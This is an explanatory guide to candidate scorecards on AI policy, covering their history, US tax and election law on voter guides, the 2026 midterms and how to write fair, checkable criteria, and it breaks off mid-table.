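# Candidate scorecards on AI policy: how they are built, how criteria are chosen, and what they achieve

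## What a candidate scorecard is and how it is meant to work

A candidate scorecard is a published rating of several politicians or candidates on one issue by a stated set of criteria. Advocacy groups usually make them, hoping that voters will reward politicians with good marks and punish those with bad ones. American groups have rated legislators since the early twentieth century, at first on labour and farming and later on issues such as the environment, taxes, religion, abortion and civil liberties. Since 2024, advocacy groups, news organisations and individuals have made scorecards on artificial intelligence (AI).

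An established example is the scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), a US environmental group that has rated members of Congress since 1970. According to LCV's *About the Scorecard*, about two dozen experts from environmental and allied organisations propose a list of votes, and a committee of LCV's board approves it. Each vote is a criterion, a rule for what a politician must have done to earn a mark. The evidence is the roll call, the official record of each member's vote. When Congress has held no vote on an important matter in a given year, LCV has occasionally scored cosponsorship (a legislator's formal signature in support of a colleague's bill) instead, and in a few cases the signing of a letter. LCV decides which side of each item counts as good. It gives all votes the same weight, except that it very occasionally counts one twice, as it did with the Inflation Reduction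 Act, the large climate and energy law of 2022.

That leaves the grade and the rule for missing evidence. LCV grades on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × pro-environment votes ÷ (votes scored − excused absences − votes the member was ineligible to cast)

Suppose LCV scores 20 votes, and a member casts 14 on the environmental side and 3 against, misses 2 without an excuse and misses 1 on medical leave. LCV excludes the medical absence but counts the two unexcused absences the same as votes against, so the score is 14 ÷ 19, or 74%. If LCV ignored all absences, the same member would get 14 ÷ 17, or 82%. Before 1987, LCV did roughly that and then deducted one to three points for each unexcused absence, which would give this member between 76% and 80%.

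Each group decides which side of a vote is the good one, and other groups choose differently. Ballotpedia's *2016 presidential candidate ratings and scorecards* lists the marks that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas received for 2014: 100 from the American Conservative Union, 10 from the liberal Americans for Democratic Action, and 0 from LCV. Politicians may even welcome a low mark from an opponent. When the conservative group Heritage Action gave the Democratic congressman Jesse Jackson Jr. a zero, he replied that zero wasn't good enough. Vote Smart, which republishes ratings from many groups, warns that some groups pick votes that favour one party, whatever issue they say they are scoring.

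An endorsement differs from a scorecard in that it recommends a candidate and need not rest on any published rule. A group may base its endorsements on its scorecard. In 2024 the Armenian National Committee of America endorsed 84 candidates for Congress based on report cards with more than forty measures, according to Asbarez's *Releases Merit-Based Legislative Report Cards Rating over Forty Pro-Armenian Metrics*. It had given failing grades to both the Trump and the Biden administrations, and endorsed nobody for president. A bill tracker follows legislation through its stages without rating the legislators who vote on it. A neutral voter guide prints the candidates' positions side by side and lets readers judge them. A pledge is a promise about future conduct. It doesn't rate anyone, but a scorecard can use it as evidence. Some products fall between these categories. The website Crowdpac,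 for example, placed the 2016 presidential candidates on a scale from "10L" (most liberal) to "10C" (most conservative) without marking either end as better.

### Where ratings came from

Ballotpedia credits the practice to the American Federation of Labor, in 1906, and the National Farmers Union, in 1919. The 1919 date is doubtful. *More Than a Score* (Charnock, 2018), a history based on the rating groups' archives, traces it to a textbook that cites no original source.

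Early efforts were rather unlike a modern scorecard. In March 1938 Labor's Non-Partisan League, a union political organisation, published a record of how members of Congress had voted on labour, farm and social bills. In July it announced grades that served as endorsements, with an A for members it supported and a D for those it opposed. Charnock compared the two lists and found only a loose relation. Some members with an A had sided with the League on just six votes out of twelve, while some with a D had done so on seven. The Wages and Hours Bill mattered most, and the League also considered committee seats and how vulnerable a member was at the next election.

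Four years later the Union for Democratic Action, a liberal group, and the magazine *The New Republic* rated Congress on twenty votes, half of them on foreign affairs. Southern Democrats who supported the president on foreign policy but opposed him on domestic policy scored well, and a critic in *The Progressive* complained that the scorecard "Makes Tories Look Like Liberals and Vice Versa". The 1944 edition used eighteen votes, only three of them on foreign affairs. Charnock calculates that the average score of Georgia's House delegation then fell from 75% to 46%, although its membership had not changed. Some of that drop may reflect a real shift in how the Georgians voted, but much of it must come from the new mix of votes.

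In January 1947 the Union became Americans for Democratic Action (ADA). That August the ADA printed a "report card" on the sitting Congress, and it has published ratings ever since (Texas Politics also gives 1947 as the date).

A score of 50 means that a legislator agreed with the ADA's agenda about half the time, according to Texas Politics, a University of Texas website. Early editions of the report card showed tables of right and wrong votes. The ADA moved to percentages during the 1950s, and by October 1957 it was calling the figure the "liberal quotient" in its press releases.

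In 1960 the conservative columnist Raymond Moley complained that the political committee of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, had distributed more than ten million copies of its voting record in 1958, against 50,000 for the ADA's. Conservatives responded with their own group, Americans for Constitutional Action (ACA), which published its first index in 1960, based on 77 Senate votes and 40 House votes. The American Conservative Union began its ratings in 1971. Dykstra recalls in *A League of their own* that LCV's early scorecards covered votes on clean water, the killing of marine mammals and supersonic aircraft. Ballotpedia cites an estimate that more than 90 organisations were rating politicians by 1984.

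Charnock's main argument is that the ADA and ACA created their scores to push the two parties in Congress apart. Political scientists have long used the same scores to measure how far the parties have diverged. Each group directed campaign help to high scorers, unevenly between the parties. In 1964 the ACA assisted 200 Republicans and 17 Democrats. Charnock concedes that the archives are too patchy to measure the groups' success in elections, so it is unclear how much their efforts contributed to polarisation.

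### Two routes to accountability

A scorecard could hold politicians accountable in two ways. Voters may learn something from it and vote differently, or politicians may anticipate their scores and change their behavior before any voter has read it. These two routes rest on different assumptions, and researchers have run experiments on both.

A scorecard can work through voters only if they see the score before they vote, which is difficult to achieve. The ACA's first index sold for $15, and one sympathetic congressman, Charles Jonas of North Carolina, complained that it cost too much to circulate widely. The group later condensed its ratings into a six-panel pamphlet and distributed about 150,000 copies, a small number for a national electorate. Voters who do see a score must also understand whose idea of "good" it reflects, and care enough about the issue to weigh it against party loyalty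 and other concerns. If both candidates have the same mark, or the challenger has no record to rate, the score gives voters little to act on.

The anticipation route requires much less of the public. A legislator has to know in advance what the group will count, which is why many groups announce a "key vote" before it takes place. The legislator must also expect the mark to bring some gain or loss, perhaps through voters, but equally through donors, volunteers or a challenger in the next primary. Finally, the legislator must have some freedom in how to vote. A member whose party leaders and constituents all want the opposite vote will accept the bad mark. Charnock found a letter from January 1960 in which Senator Allen Ellender of Louisiana thanked the ACA for its recommendations and promised to "bear them in mind" when the issues came up. This is the reaction the ACA wanted, but it is weak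 evidence because a courteous reply does not commit a senator to anything.

Campaign money can also influence candidates before it is spent on their races. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, the researcher Molly White argues that the AI industry's election spending matters less for any one seat than as a message to other candidates who are thinking of taking a side. A scorecard carries some of the same threat if the group behind it has money to spend. A group with neither money nor members has to rely on politicians believing that voters will notice its scorecard.

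### How a bill reaches a recorded vote

Most scorecards draw on votes in Congress, but Congress votes on few of the bills before it. After a member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, it goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. Members introduce more than ten thousand bills in each two-year Congress, and a few hundred become law.

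A bill that clears committee still needs time on the floor, and the majority party's leaders control the schedule. In the House, 218 members can force a vote by signing a discharge petition, but those from the majority must defy their own leaders to sign. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so even a united majority usually needs votes from the other party. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Any bill still unfinished when the Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one.

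Even when a bill passes, there may be no record of how each member voted. Either chamber can approve a bill by voice vote, with members calling out aye or no, or by unanimous consent, when nobody objects. A roll call takes place only if enough members ask for one. Congress also folds small measures into very large bills, such as the annual defence bill, and a vote on the whole bill reveals little about a member's view of one clause. Leaders also tend to avoid floor votes on issues that would split their own party. The ADA's 1947 report card warned that the record "makes the Democratic party look better than it really is" because several divisive issues had never come to a vote.

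### AI in the midterms of 2026

AI entered the congressional elections of November 2026 largely through money and through data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates, took opposite sides. Leading the Future, with large gifts from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation and one national rulebook. Public First, backed by the AI company Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, though most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. The two networks' advertisements largely avoided AI, according to Curi (2026),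 in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, but candidates were more willing to raise the subject. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against the large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements on "tech accountability", compared with two Democratic advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group has an interest in a high count, and many of the 2026 advertisements concerned living costs or corruption more than AI. Still, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, counts opposition to them among the forces in key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

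Congress had by then produced many proposals on AI but little law. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. The broadest came from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it in June. It would require large developers of frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, to publish safety frameworks, and would override state laws on AI development for three years (preemption). Other bipartisan bills would set up federal testing of advanced models or require a "kill switch". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none had enough support to pass seven weeks before the election. President Trump opposed new restrictions, and the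 Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. After the election, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still treated a federal standard as a possibility. Congress had acted on narrower matters. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act became law, making it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, without a roll call. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

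## Deciding the purpose, whom to score and what the law allows

A group planning an AI scorecard has to decide the scorecard's purpose before writing criteria. It may want to inform voters, press sitting legislators, decide whom to fund, or make candidates take a position. These aims call for different release dates, tones and lists of people to score, and US law bars charities from pursuing some of these aims.

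### Four purposes

Voters need a scorecard that covers the candidates on their ballot and reaches them shortly before they vote. Democracy Defenders Action says its *Stop Corruption Now Scorecard* (2026) is meant to inform voters, and released it on 16 September, seven weeks before the midterms. Its tone suits a campaign, with an introduction that accuses the majority party of enriching the very wealthy and promises to show which members are "turning a blind eye". But the scorecard rates only sitting members of Congress, so voters learn nothing from it about challengers. It also came too late for nearly all the primaries, which effectively decide who wins the seat in districts that always elect the same party.

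A group that wants to press legislators works to the calendar of Congress instead. Club for Growth, a conservative group concerned with taxes and spending, sends "key vote" alerts before roll calls whenever it can and publishes scores afterwards. According to Club for Growth's *2025 Scorecard Methodology*, its sister foundation examined all 1,021 floor votes of the year and chose 36 to score. Such a scorecard leaves out challengers because they have no vote to change. Members who score at least 90, both for the year and over their careers, receive an award. Awards make sense for a group that will want the same members' votes next year, since a scorecard that only condemns gives them little reason to improve.

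A group deciding whom to fund needs to rate challengers and candidates for open seats before the primaries. It can limit itself to races where its money might make a difference, and tone hardly matters because the readers are donors. Electoral tactics can influence the scores, as they did in the grades of Labor's Non-Partisan League in 1938. The group can avoid this by scoring everyone first and then choosing among the high scorers on other grounds.

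Many candidates have never said anything about AI. A group preparing a scorecard can get them to state their positions by writing to everyone in a race months ahead, with neutral questions and a publication date that serves as a deadline. Candidates are probably more willing to answer a group that has not already attacked them. The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* gives voters five questions to ask candidates and does not rate any candidate by name.

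### Incumbents and challengers

Incumbents have a record in Congress and most challengers do not, so a single rubric (the full set of criteria and marks) can favour either. Suppose a rubric has ten points, six for votes and cosponsorships in Congress and four for public statements. A challenger who has never held office can score at most 4, even with full marks for statements. An incumbent who earns 3 points for votes and cosponsorships and 2 for statements scores 5.

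The group might decide that this is unfair and divide each person's points by the number that person could have earned. The challenger then scores 4 out of 4, or 100%, and beats an incumbent who scores 90% after earning 5 of the 6 points for votes and bills and all 4 for statements. The first method treats never having held office as opposition, and the second gives a promise as much weight as a vote.

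Rating only incumbents, as Club for Growth and Democracy Defenders Action do, keeps the scores comparable, but voters see a score for only one candidate in each race, and none where the incumbent is retiring. A group that wants to cover everyone can publish two scores, one for the record in office and one for stated positions, and leave the first blank for newcomers. Some challengers have served in state legislatures, which have voted on far more AI bills than Congress has, but those votes concern different bills and can't be scored on the same scale as votes in Congress.

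Incumbents have little record on AI, so the gap between them and challengers is smaller than on most issues. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, for example, separates only one senator from the rest. This lack of a record makes it more attractive to score stated positions and more tempting to include challengers, but including them raises tax-law problems for a charity.

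### What US tax law allows

The discussion of the law here and below is an outline, not legal advice. Much depends on the details of a case, so a group should consult a lawyer before publishing.

Charities that are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can offer donors a tax deduction. In return, they may not take part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. Congress added this ban, often called the Johnson Amendment, in 1954. A charity can break it without endorsing anyone. In *The Restriction of Political Campaign Intervention by Section 501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Organizations*, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) warned that biased voter education is a violation even if it only has the effect of favouring a candidate.

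The IRS explains how it applies the ban through revenue rulings, which are published answers about particular sets of facts. *Rev. Rul. 78-248* (1978) describes four imaginary charities:

1. One publishes the votes of all members of Congress every year, on a wide range of subjects, without comment. The IRS allows this.
2. Another asks all candidates for governor about a wide variety of issues, chosen for their importance to voters as a whole, and prints every answer. The IRS allows this too.
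3. A charity sends out a similar questionnaire, but some questions show a bias. This is campaign intervention, and the charity loses its exemption.
4. A land conservation charity compiles incumbents' votes on selected conservation issues and distributes the guide widely during an election campaign. The guide is factual and endorses nobody, but the charity still loses its exemption.

The conservation charity's case is the most worrying for anyone planning an AI scorecard. The IRS reasoned that a guide with "emphasis on one area of concern" could not have nonpartisan voter education as its purpose. A charity that compiled votes on AI alone and distributed the result in October would be doing much the same thing, even if its data were accurate and its wording neutral.

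Two years later, in *Rev. Rul. 80-282* (1980), the IRS allowed a charity to publish a voting record on selected issues. The charity had a monthly newsletter with a few thousand readers nationwide. After each session of Congress, it planned to print all members' votes on issues it cared about, state its own position and mark whether each member had agreed. The IRS conceded that neither the format nor the content was neutral. But the newsletter covered every incumbent, did not identify who was running again, mentioned no election and did not compare anyone with a rival. It also warned readers that a few votes are a poor basis for judging a legislator. The deciding factors were that the charity sent the newsletter only to its usual readers, did not aim it at any particular district and did not time it to an election.

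A charity's scorecard may therefore take sides on AI policy, as long as it stays away from the election. This suits a group that wants to press legislators but is nearly useless for one that wants to reach voters. The ruling also dates from a time of printed newsletters, and it does not settle how the IRS would treat a free web page, which is harder to call a small distribution because anyone can read and share it.

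*Rev. Rul. 2007-41* (2007) covers 21 further situations and lists seven factors for judging a statement on an issue. The IRS asks whether the statement:

- identifies a candidate;
- approves or disapproves of a candidate's positions or actions;
- appears close to the election;
- refers to voting or an election;
- concerns an issue that divides the candidates;
- belongs to a series that the charity runs regardless of elections;
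- follows the timing of some other event, such as a scheduled vote on a bill.

Two of its examples show how these factors combine. In the first, a university buys newspaper advertisements shortly before a primary, asking readers to tell a named senator to vote for an education bill. The IRS allows this because the Senate is about to vote on the bill, the advertisement does not mention the election, and education has not been an issue between the senator and any opponent. In the second, an education charity runs a radio advertisement asking listeners to tell a named governor what they think of underfunded schools. The IRS counts this as campaign intervention because no vote is due, the advertisement is not part of an ongoing series, and the governor's opponent has made school funding a campaign issue. By this reasoning, an AI charity can name a senator in an advertisement just before a vote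 on preemption, but the advertisement is more likely to count as campaign intervention if a rival is already attacking that senator over AI.

The 2007 ruling also treats a charity's website like its printed material, and makes the charity responsible for the links it sets up. A charity's leaders and staff may speak for themselves. If a university president praises a candidate in the alumni newsletter, the praise counts as the university's, even if the president personally paid for the column, but a minister's praise at the candidate's headquarters does not count as the church's. Individuals have made several AI scorecards, and someone who works for a charity can make one privately if they don't use the charity's money, website or events.

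Charities also have to be careful about asking candidates for pledges. In *Rev. Rul. 76-456* (1976), the IRS held that a charity intervenes in a campaign if it asks candidates to sign a code of fair campaign practices, because publishing who signed and who refused may influence voters.

Organisations under section 501(c)(4), the form that many advocacy groups choose, have more freedom. They may grade candidates, compare rivals and endorse, as long as their primary activity is promoting social welfare. Campaigning for candidates does not count towards that, and the law sets no exact percentage for how much of their activity it may be. Donors get no charitable deduction, and the organisation may owe tax on its campaign spending or its investment income, whichever is smaller. Many charities have a 501(c)(4) arm because it can campaign, though the charity may not pay for that campaigning.

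### The dispute over churches, and how the IRS enforces the ban

These rulings were still current in July 2026, when the IRS's *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations* listed those of 1978, 1980 and 2007. The main attempt to change the law concerns churches. The National Religious Broadcasters and others sued in 2024, and in July 2025 the IRS agreed to a settlement that would have let two churches discuss candidates freely (Bloomberg Government, *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling*, 2026). A federal judge in Texas, J. Campbell Barker, refused to approve it on 31 March 2026. According to The Christian Post's *Judge rejects IRS agreement to let pastors endorse political candidates* (2026), Barker found that two statutes bar courts from granting such relief in tax matters, even when both sides want it.

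The broadcasters appealed, and in September the Justice Department took their side. Da Silva (2026), writing for the broadcasters in *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case*, explains that the appeal is only about whether the judge should have dismissed the case, not whether the ban is constitutional. The settlement covers a narrow category of church speech, so an AI charity would gain nothing directly from it, though TaxProf Blog's *Judge Blocks IRS Deal Allowing Churches to Endorse Political Candidates* (2026) reported that the Treasury and the IRS planned to release new guidance.

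Enforcement has been mild. The IRS reported in a 2008 letter that it had examined fewer than half of the allegations it had received since 2004. It found violations at more than two thirds of the organisations it did examine, gave most of them a warning, and proposed to revoke the exemption "only in a few egregious cases". Still, a charity that breaks the rules could lose its exemption, which would endanger everything else it does.

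### Federal election law

Tax law governs what kind of organisation may publish a scorecard, and election law governs how it may do so. Election law also applies to individuals and companies. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces it for elections to Congress and the presidency, while states have their own rules for state offices.

Under 11 CFR 114.4(c), any corporation or union may distribute the voting records of members of Congress to the public. Most advocacy groups are corporations in this sense. According to the FEC's *Distributing voting records to the general public*, the cost does not count as campaign spending if the material does not expressly advocate anyone's election or defeat and the group does not coordinate the content or distribution with a candidate or party. Voter guides that meet the same two conditions are also exempt.

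Federal regulations define express advocacy at 11 CFR 100.22. The definition includes phrases such as "re-elect your Congressman" and "vote Pro-Choice" next to a list of candidates described as pro-choice. "Vote for safe AI" above a list of candidates graded A would almost certainly qualify. The definition also covers anything that a reasonable person could only read as urging the election or defeat of a particular candidate.

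A bare voting record falls outside the definition. Syfert's *Fed. Election Comm'n v. Cent. Long Island Tax Reform Immediately Comm* records that in 1980 a federal appeals court dismissed the FEC's complaint about a bulletin that reported a politician's votes without urging readers to elect or defeat anyone. But small design choices can matter. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, paid $28,000 in 2006 over a guide comparing candidates in the 2004 election, although the FEC accepted three similar guides. The Center for Effective Government concluded that check boxes, which the three accepted guides lacked, seem to have made the difference.

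The FEC removed its ban on express advocacy by corporations after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* (Federal Register, 2014). A group that tells people how to vote must report its spending and state who paid. It must report within 48 hours once it spends $10,000, or within 24 hours once it spends $1,000 in the last 20 days before an election. Television and radio advertisements that only name a candidate can also require reports if they run within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. Unpaid internet posts become "public communications" under FEC rules only if someone pays to promote them. It is still illegal for a corporation to coordinate its spending with a candidate.

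The regulation on voter guides also lists conditions that a guide can meet instead of avoiding express advocacy, including equal prominence for all candidates and no scoring of their answers that conveys an "electioneering message". The courts struck down these conditions in the 1990s, in a case brought by the Maine Right to Life Committee, an anti-abortion group, and Robin Clifton, a reader of its guides. The conditions are still in the regulation's text, so someone who doesn't know about the ruling might conclude that scoring a questionnaire is risky.

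The FEC's 1996 rules required groups to contact candidates about a guide only in writing and to give all candidates equal space. Boudin (1997), in *Clifton v. Federal Election*, rejected both requirements for the appeals court. The Supreme Court had earlier struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to give candidates equal space to answer attacks, and Boudin saw little difference between that law and telling an advocacy group how to fill its guide. He also considered written questions a poor substitute for conversation when a politician's votes seem to contradict each other. One judge dissented on the oral contact ban, seeing a compelling reason to limit the influence of big money. The lower court also struck down the ban on electioneering messages in 1998, according to the FEC's summary of the case, but the wording is still in the regulation.

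A scorecard maker may call a candidate's office, ask about an odd vote, grade the answer and give one candidate more space than another. But if the maker lets the campaign help decide what the scorecard contains or where it is distributed, the FEC can investigate this as a disguised contribution.

News organisations are exempt from most of these rules. The cost of a news story, commentary or editorial does not count as campaign spending unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. The exemption covers online publications, but an advocacy group cannot claim it just by calling something a newspaper. Massachusetts Citizens for Life, another anti-abortion group, claimed the exemption for a special election edition of its newsletter that rated candidates. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 1986, partly because the group had sent the edition to about twenty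 times as many people as usually received the newsletter.

### The United Kingdom and Australia

Unlike American law, which distinguishes express advocacy from other speech, British law covers material that one could reasonably regard as intended to influence people to vote for or against certain parties, or candidates with certain opinions. A scorecard that praised supporters of AI regulation in the months before a general election might well meet that test without naming a party. A group that spends enough on such material must register with the Electoral Commission and keep to spending limits. Charities may campaign on policy but may not support a party or candidate.

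In Australia, if the dominant purpose of the material is to influence how people vote in a federal election, the group must say who authorised it and disclose its spending if that exceeds a threshold. Australian charities have more freedom than American ones. The Charities Act 2013 bars them from having the purpose of promoting or opposing a candidate, but expressly permits them to compare and rank candidates' policies. Both countries exempt ordinary news reporting and editorials.

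### One scorecard, three publishers

A hypothetical scorecard gives every candidate for Congress a letter grade on AI, based on votes, bills and public statements. It comes out on 1 October of an election year, with paid online advertisements in twenty close districts. The words "Vote for safe AI" appear at the top, above the names of everyone with an A. A US charity, its 501(c)(4) arm and a commercial newspaper would each face different legal rules on publishing it.

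| Part of the scorecard | Charity | 501(c)(4) arm | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents' votes, marked as good or bad | Keep, for all members | Keep | Keep |
| Grades for challengers | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Release on 1 October | Move to after the session | Keep | Keep |
| Advertisements in close districts | Remove | Keep, and state who paid | Risky outside its normal promotion |
| "Vote for safe AI" and the list | Remove | Keep, and report the spending | Keep, as an editorial |

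The charity is left with something close to the 1980 newsletter, a table of how all members voted, with its own view of each vote and a warning about the limits of voting records. It would be wise to also drop the letter grades, because an overall grade looks more like a judgment of the person than a record of votes does. If the charity links to its arm's version during the campaign, it may be responsible for that version too.

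The 501(c)(4) arm can publish nearly everything except content it has worked out with a campaign, and it cannot use any of the charity's money. If the arm dropped the slogan and the list, and the rest contained no express advocacy, the advertisements would not count as independent campaign spending.

The law requires the newspaper to cut almost nothing from the scorecard, as long as it runs in the paper's ordinary pages. The same applies to a commercial magazine such as Newsweek, which has published its own AI scorecard. A non-profit newsroom may have less freedom, because many are 501(c)(3) organisations and the press exemption, which is part of election law, does not protect their tax status. A newsroom with that status may report how members voted on AI, but it cannot tell readers whom to elect.

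## Writing a criterion that is fair and checkable

A usable criterion specifies the act that earns a mark, the period covered and the evidence required, so that someone outside the group could repeat the marking. Groups often start from a slogan such as "supports safe AI", but nearly every politician would agree with that, and two researchers could apply it to the same record and reach opposite results.

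### The tests

A criterion should rest on something the politician did in public on a known date, such as a vote, a cosponsorship or a written statement, so that readers can look it up and the politician cannot deny it. Reputation and work done in private do not qualify. In September 2026, for example, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe AI models. Nobody had published a text, and the reported terms came from unnamed aides, a lobbyist and another insider (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A group that scored the senators on this draft would have had to rely on rumours about it.

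Two people who mark the same record should give it the same mark, since otherwise the score depends on who did the research. BallotReady, a publisher of voter guides, explains in its *Research Process* that it records only "succinct, specific, and actionable" stances and leaves out broad ones such as "I support veterans". The Center for Humane Technology's *AI elections voter guide* relies on judgement instead. A candidate earns green by understanding the problem with AI, having workable solutions and showing concern for the public interest, and red by dismissing the problem. This suits a voter forming a private opinion after talking to a candidate. But two researchers could easily disagree about whether a senator "understands" AI, so a group that used such wording would need to measure inter-rater agreement (how often its researchers give the same mark).

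Politicians should lose marks for inaction only when they had the power and opportunity to act. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Until the leaders schedule one, a scorecard can't grade other senators on how they voted. A criterion about scheduling could fairly apply to Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and to the majority leader, John Thune, but to hardly anyone else. Cruz cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Any member can cosponsor a bill in their own chamber, but only after somebody introduces it. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their AI bill in June 2026 as a discussion draft, as one of the people behind it explains in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking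 the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, so colleagues could publicly support or criticize it but could not yet cosponsor it.

A criterion should also distinguish between politicians. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium on state AI laws does little to distinguish between senators, and it can mislead readers about their positions. Cruz had proposed the moratorium, and two months after the vote he released a plan that would still "prevent burdensome state AI regulations", according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

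The group should settle the wording of its criteria before it knows the results. Suppose it plans to mark down anyone who backs a freeze on state AI laws, then discovers that a favourite member has cosponsored a bill with a short freeze. It will be tempted to make an exception for freezes of less than three years. The exception may be sensible, but the group would be writing it for one person. Publishing a dated rubric before the research starts makes this harder to do quietly. However, the group can't tell whether a criterion distinguishes between politicians without looking at some records. It can test the criterion on members who are about to retire, as long as it leaves them out of the finished scorecard. If the wording has to change later, the group should mark everyone again and tell readers what it changed.

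A criterion must give the same mark for the same act, whichever party the candidate belongs to. In September 2025, Roll Call reported that Democrats on a Senate subcommittee had questioned President Trump's order on political bias in AI. A criterion that rewarded criticism of this order would mostly record party membership. A criterion about freezing state laws is fairer, because Obernolte and Trahan, who come from different parties, would get the same mark for the freeze in their joint draft. One party may still score much higher overall. This is a reason to reread the wording, but it doesn't prove bias if the party's members did act differently.

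Finally, the group should say openly which answer it considers good. According to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), what it means for a politician to get AI right "depends on which rival super PAC you ask". If a scorecard states that it rewards support for stronger regulation, a reader who favours light regulation can still use it by reversing the ranking. The group should also disclose any judgements it borrows. For example, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's (EPIC) *AI Legislation Scorecard* is a rubric for rating the strength of AI bills. A group that gave marks for cosponsoring the bills EPIC rates highly would be adopting a privacy organisation's idea of a strong bill.

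### A scorecard that judged no proposals

One scorecard from 2024 put checkability above almost everything else. For the Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024), this advocacy group's staff looked at campaign websites in late August. They covered the presidential tickets and Senate candidates in battleground states or running for open seats. The rules were short:

- Red: the website does not mention AI.
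- Yellow: the website mentions AI but has no specific policy proposal.
- Green: the website has at least one specific policy proposal on AI.

The Center for AI Policy's *Stoplight Report* (2024) found that only 4 of 30 websites had a single clear position on AI policy, and that most did not mention AI. The group wrote that it did not "approve or disapprove" of any campaign's position.

Anyone with a browser could repeat most of this work in an afternoon. The rules treat both parties alike, and they treat challengers and incumbents equally because any campaign can put a paragraph about AI on its website. But the group defined red as no mention of AI, while elsewhere on the page it said red means the campaign has made no clear statement on AI policy. A website that listed AI among the industries of the future would be yellow under the first meaning and red under the second. The yellow and green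 marks also depend on what counts as "specific", which the page does not define. Campaigns also edit their websites, so a scorer needs to save a dated copy.

The larger problem is that the colours did not show what a candidate wanted to do about AI. A candidate who proposed banning all state AI laws would get green, and so would one who proposed licensing every frontier model. A senator who had written several AI bills but left them off the campaign website would get red. Voters could learn from the colours who was talking about AI, which had some value when so few candidates were, but not whom to support. The Center for AI Policy did express some of its own views alongside the colours. It encouraged voters in races with a red light to ask their candidate how they would "require safe AI", and called the general silence unacceptable. It published its judgement of the candidates in *Congressional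 Endorsements for Election 2024*, which accompanied a separate questionnaire.

By 2026 many more candidates were talking about AI, so a scorecard of this kind would probably rate many of them green and show few differences between them. A group that wants to show more has to judge the candidates' proposals, which means deciding which problems its scorecard covers.

### What counts as AI safety

People use "AI safety" to refer to different concerns. Some mean the risk that frontier AI causes a catastrophe, and want binding standards, audits or a power to stop a release. The Center for Humane Technology's guide gives more space to job losses, chatbots that harm children, and data centres. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only action in Congress that looked plausible before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" measure on the electricity costs of AI. Law360's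 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes two Democratic proposals made on the same day. A House member wanted to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, while the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee offered a framework for catastrophic risks.

The choice among these subjects changes who scores well. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act, and Cruz sponsored the Senate version. He would be near the top of a scorecard about sexual deepfakes and near the bottom of one about state AI laws. His ranking on catastrophic risk may have changed in September, when he wrote that he was working with Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar on biological and nuclear threats.

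Other senators' scores would also depend on which AI issue a scorecard covers. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* attributes the moratorium's failure largely to a dispute between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who negotiated new text and then abruptly turned against it. The article discusses Blackburn under the heading "kids-first purists". According to Lawfare, Senator Tom Cotton has proposed a Chip Security Act, which would require advanced AI chips to carry location tracking so that the government can enforce export controls. Because the bill would impose a binding rule on a powerful industry, it would earn Cotton full marks on a scorecard about chip exports, but nothing on one about testing models.

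A group can try to avoid the choice by including everything. OpenPolicy AI, a website by Juhyun Nam and Grady McCarter, scores all 100 senators against the five AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The indicators in OpenPolicy AI's *Our Scoring Formula* include rural access, small business access, worker training, privacy, content labelling, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and liability. The AI model Claude decides whether each vote, bill or statement concerns AI and which way it points, and a fixed formula then turns the results into scores. The site's pages on individual senators show how much depends on the principle:

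| Senator | Growth and well-being | Fairness | Transparency | Safety | Accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
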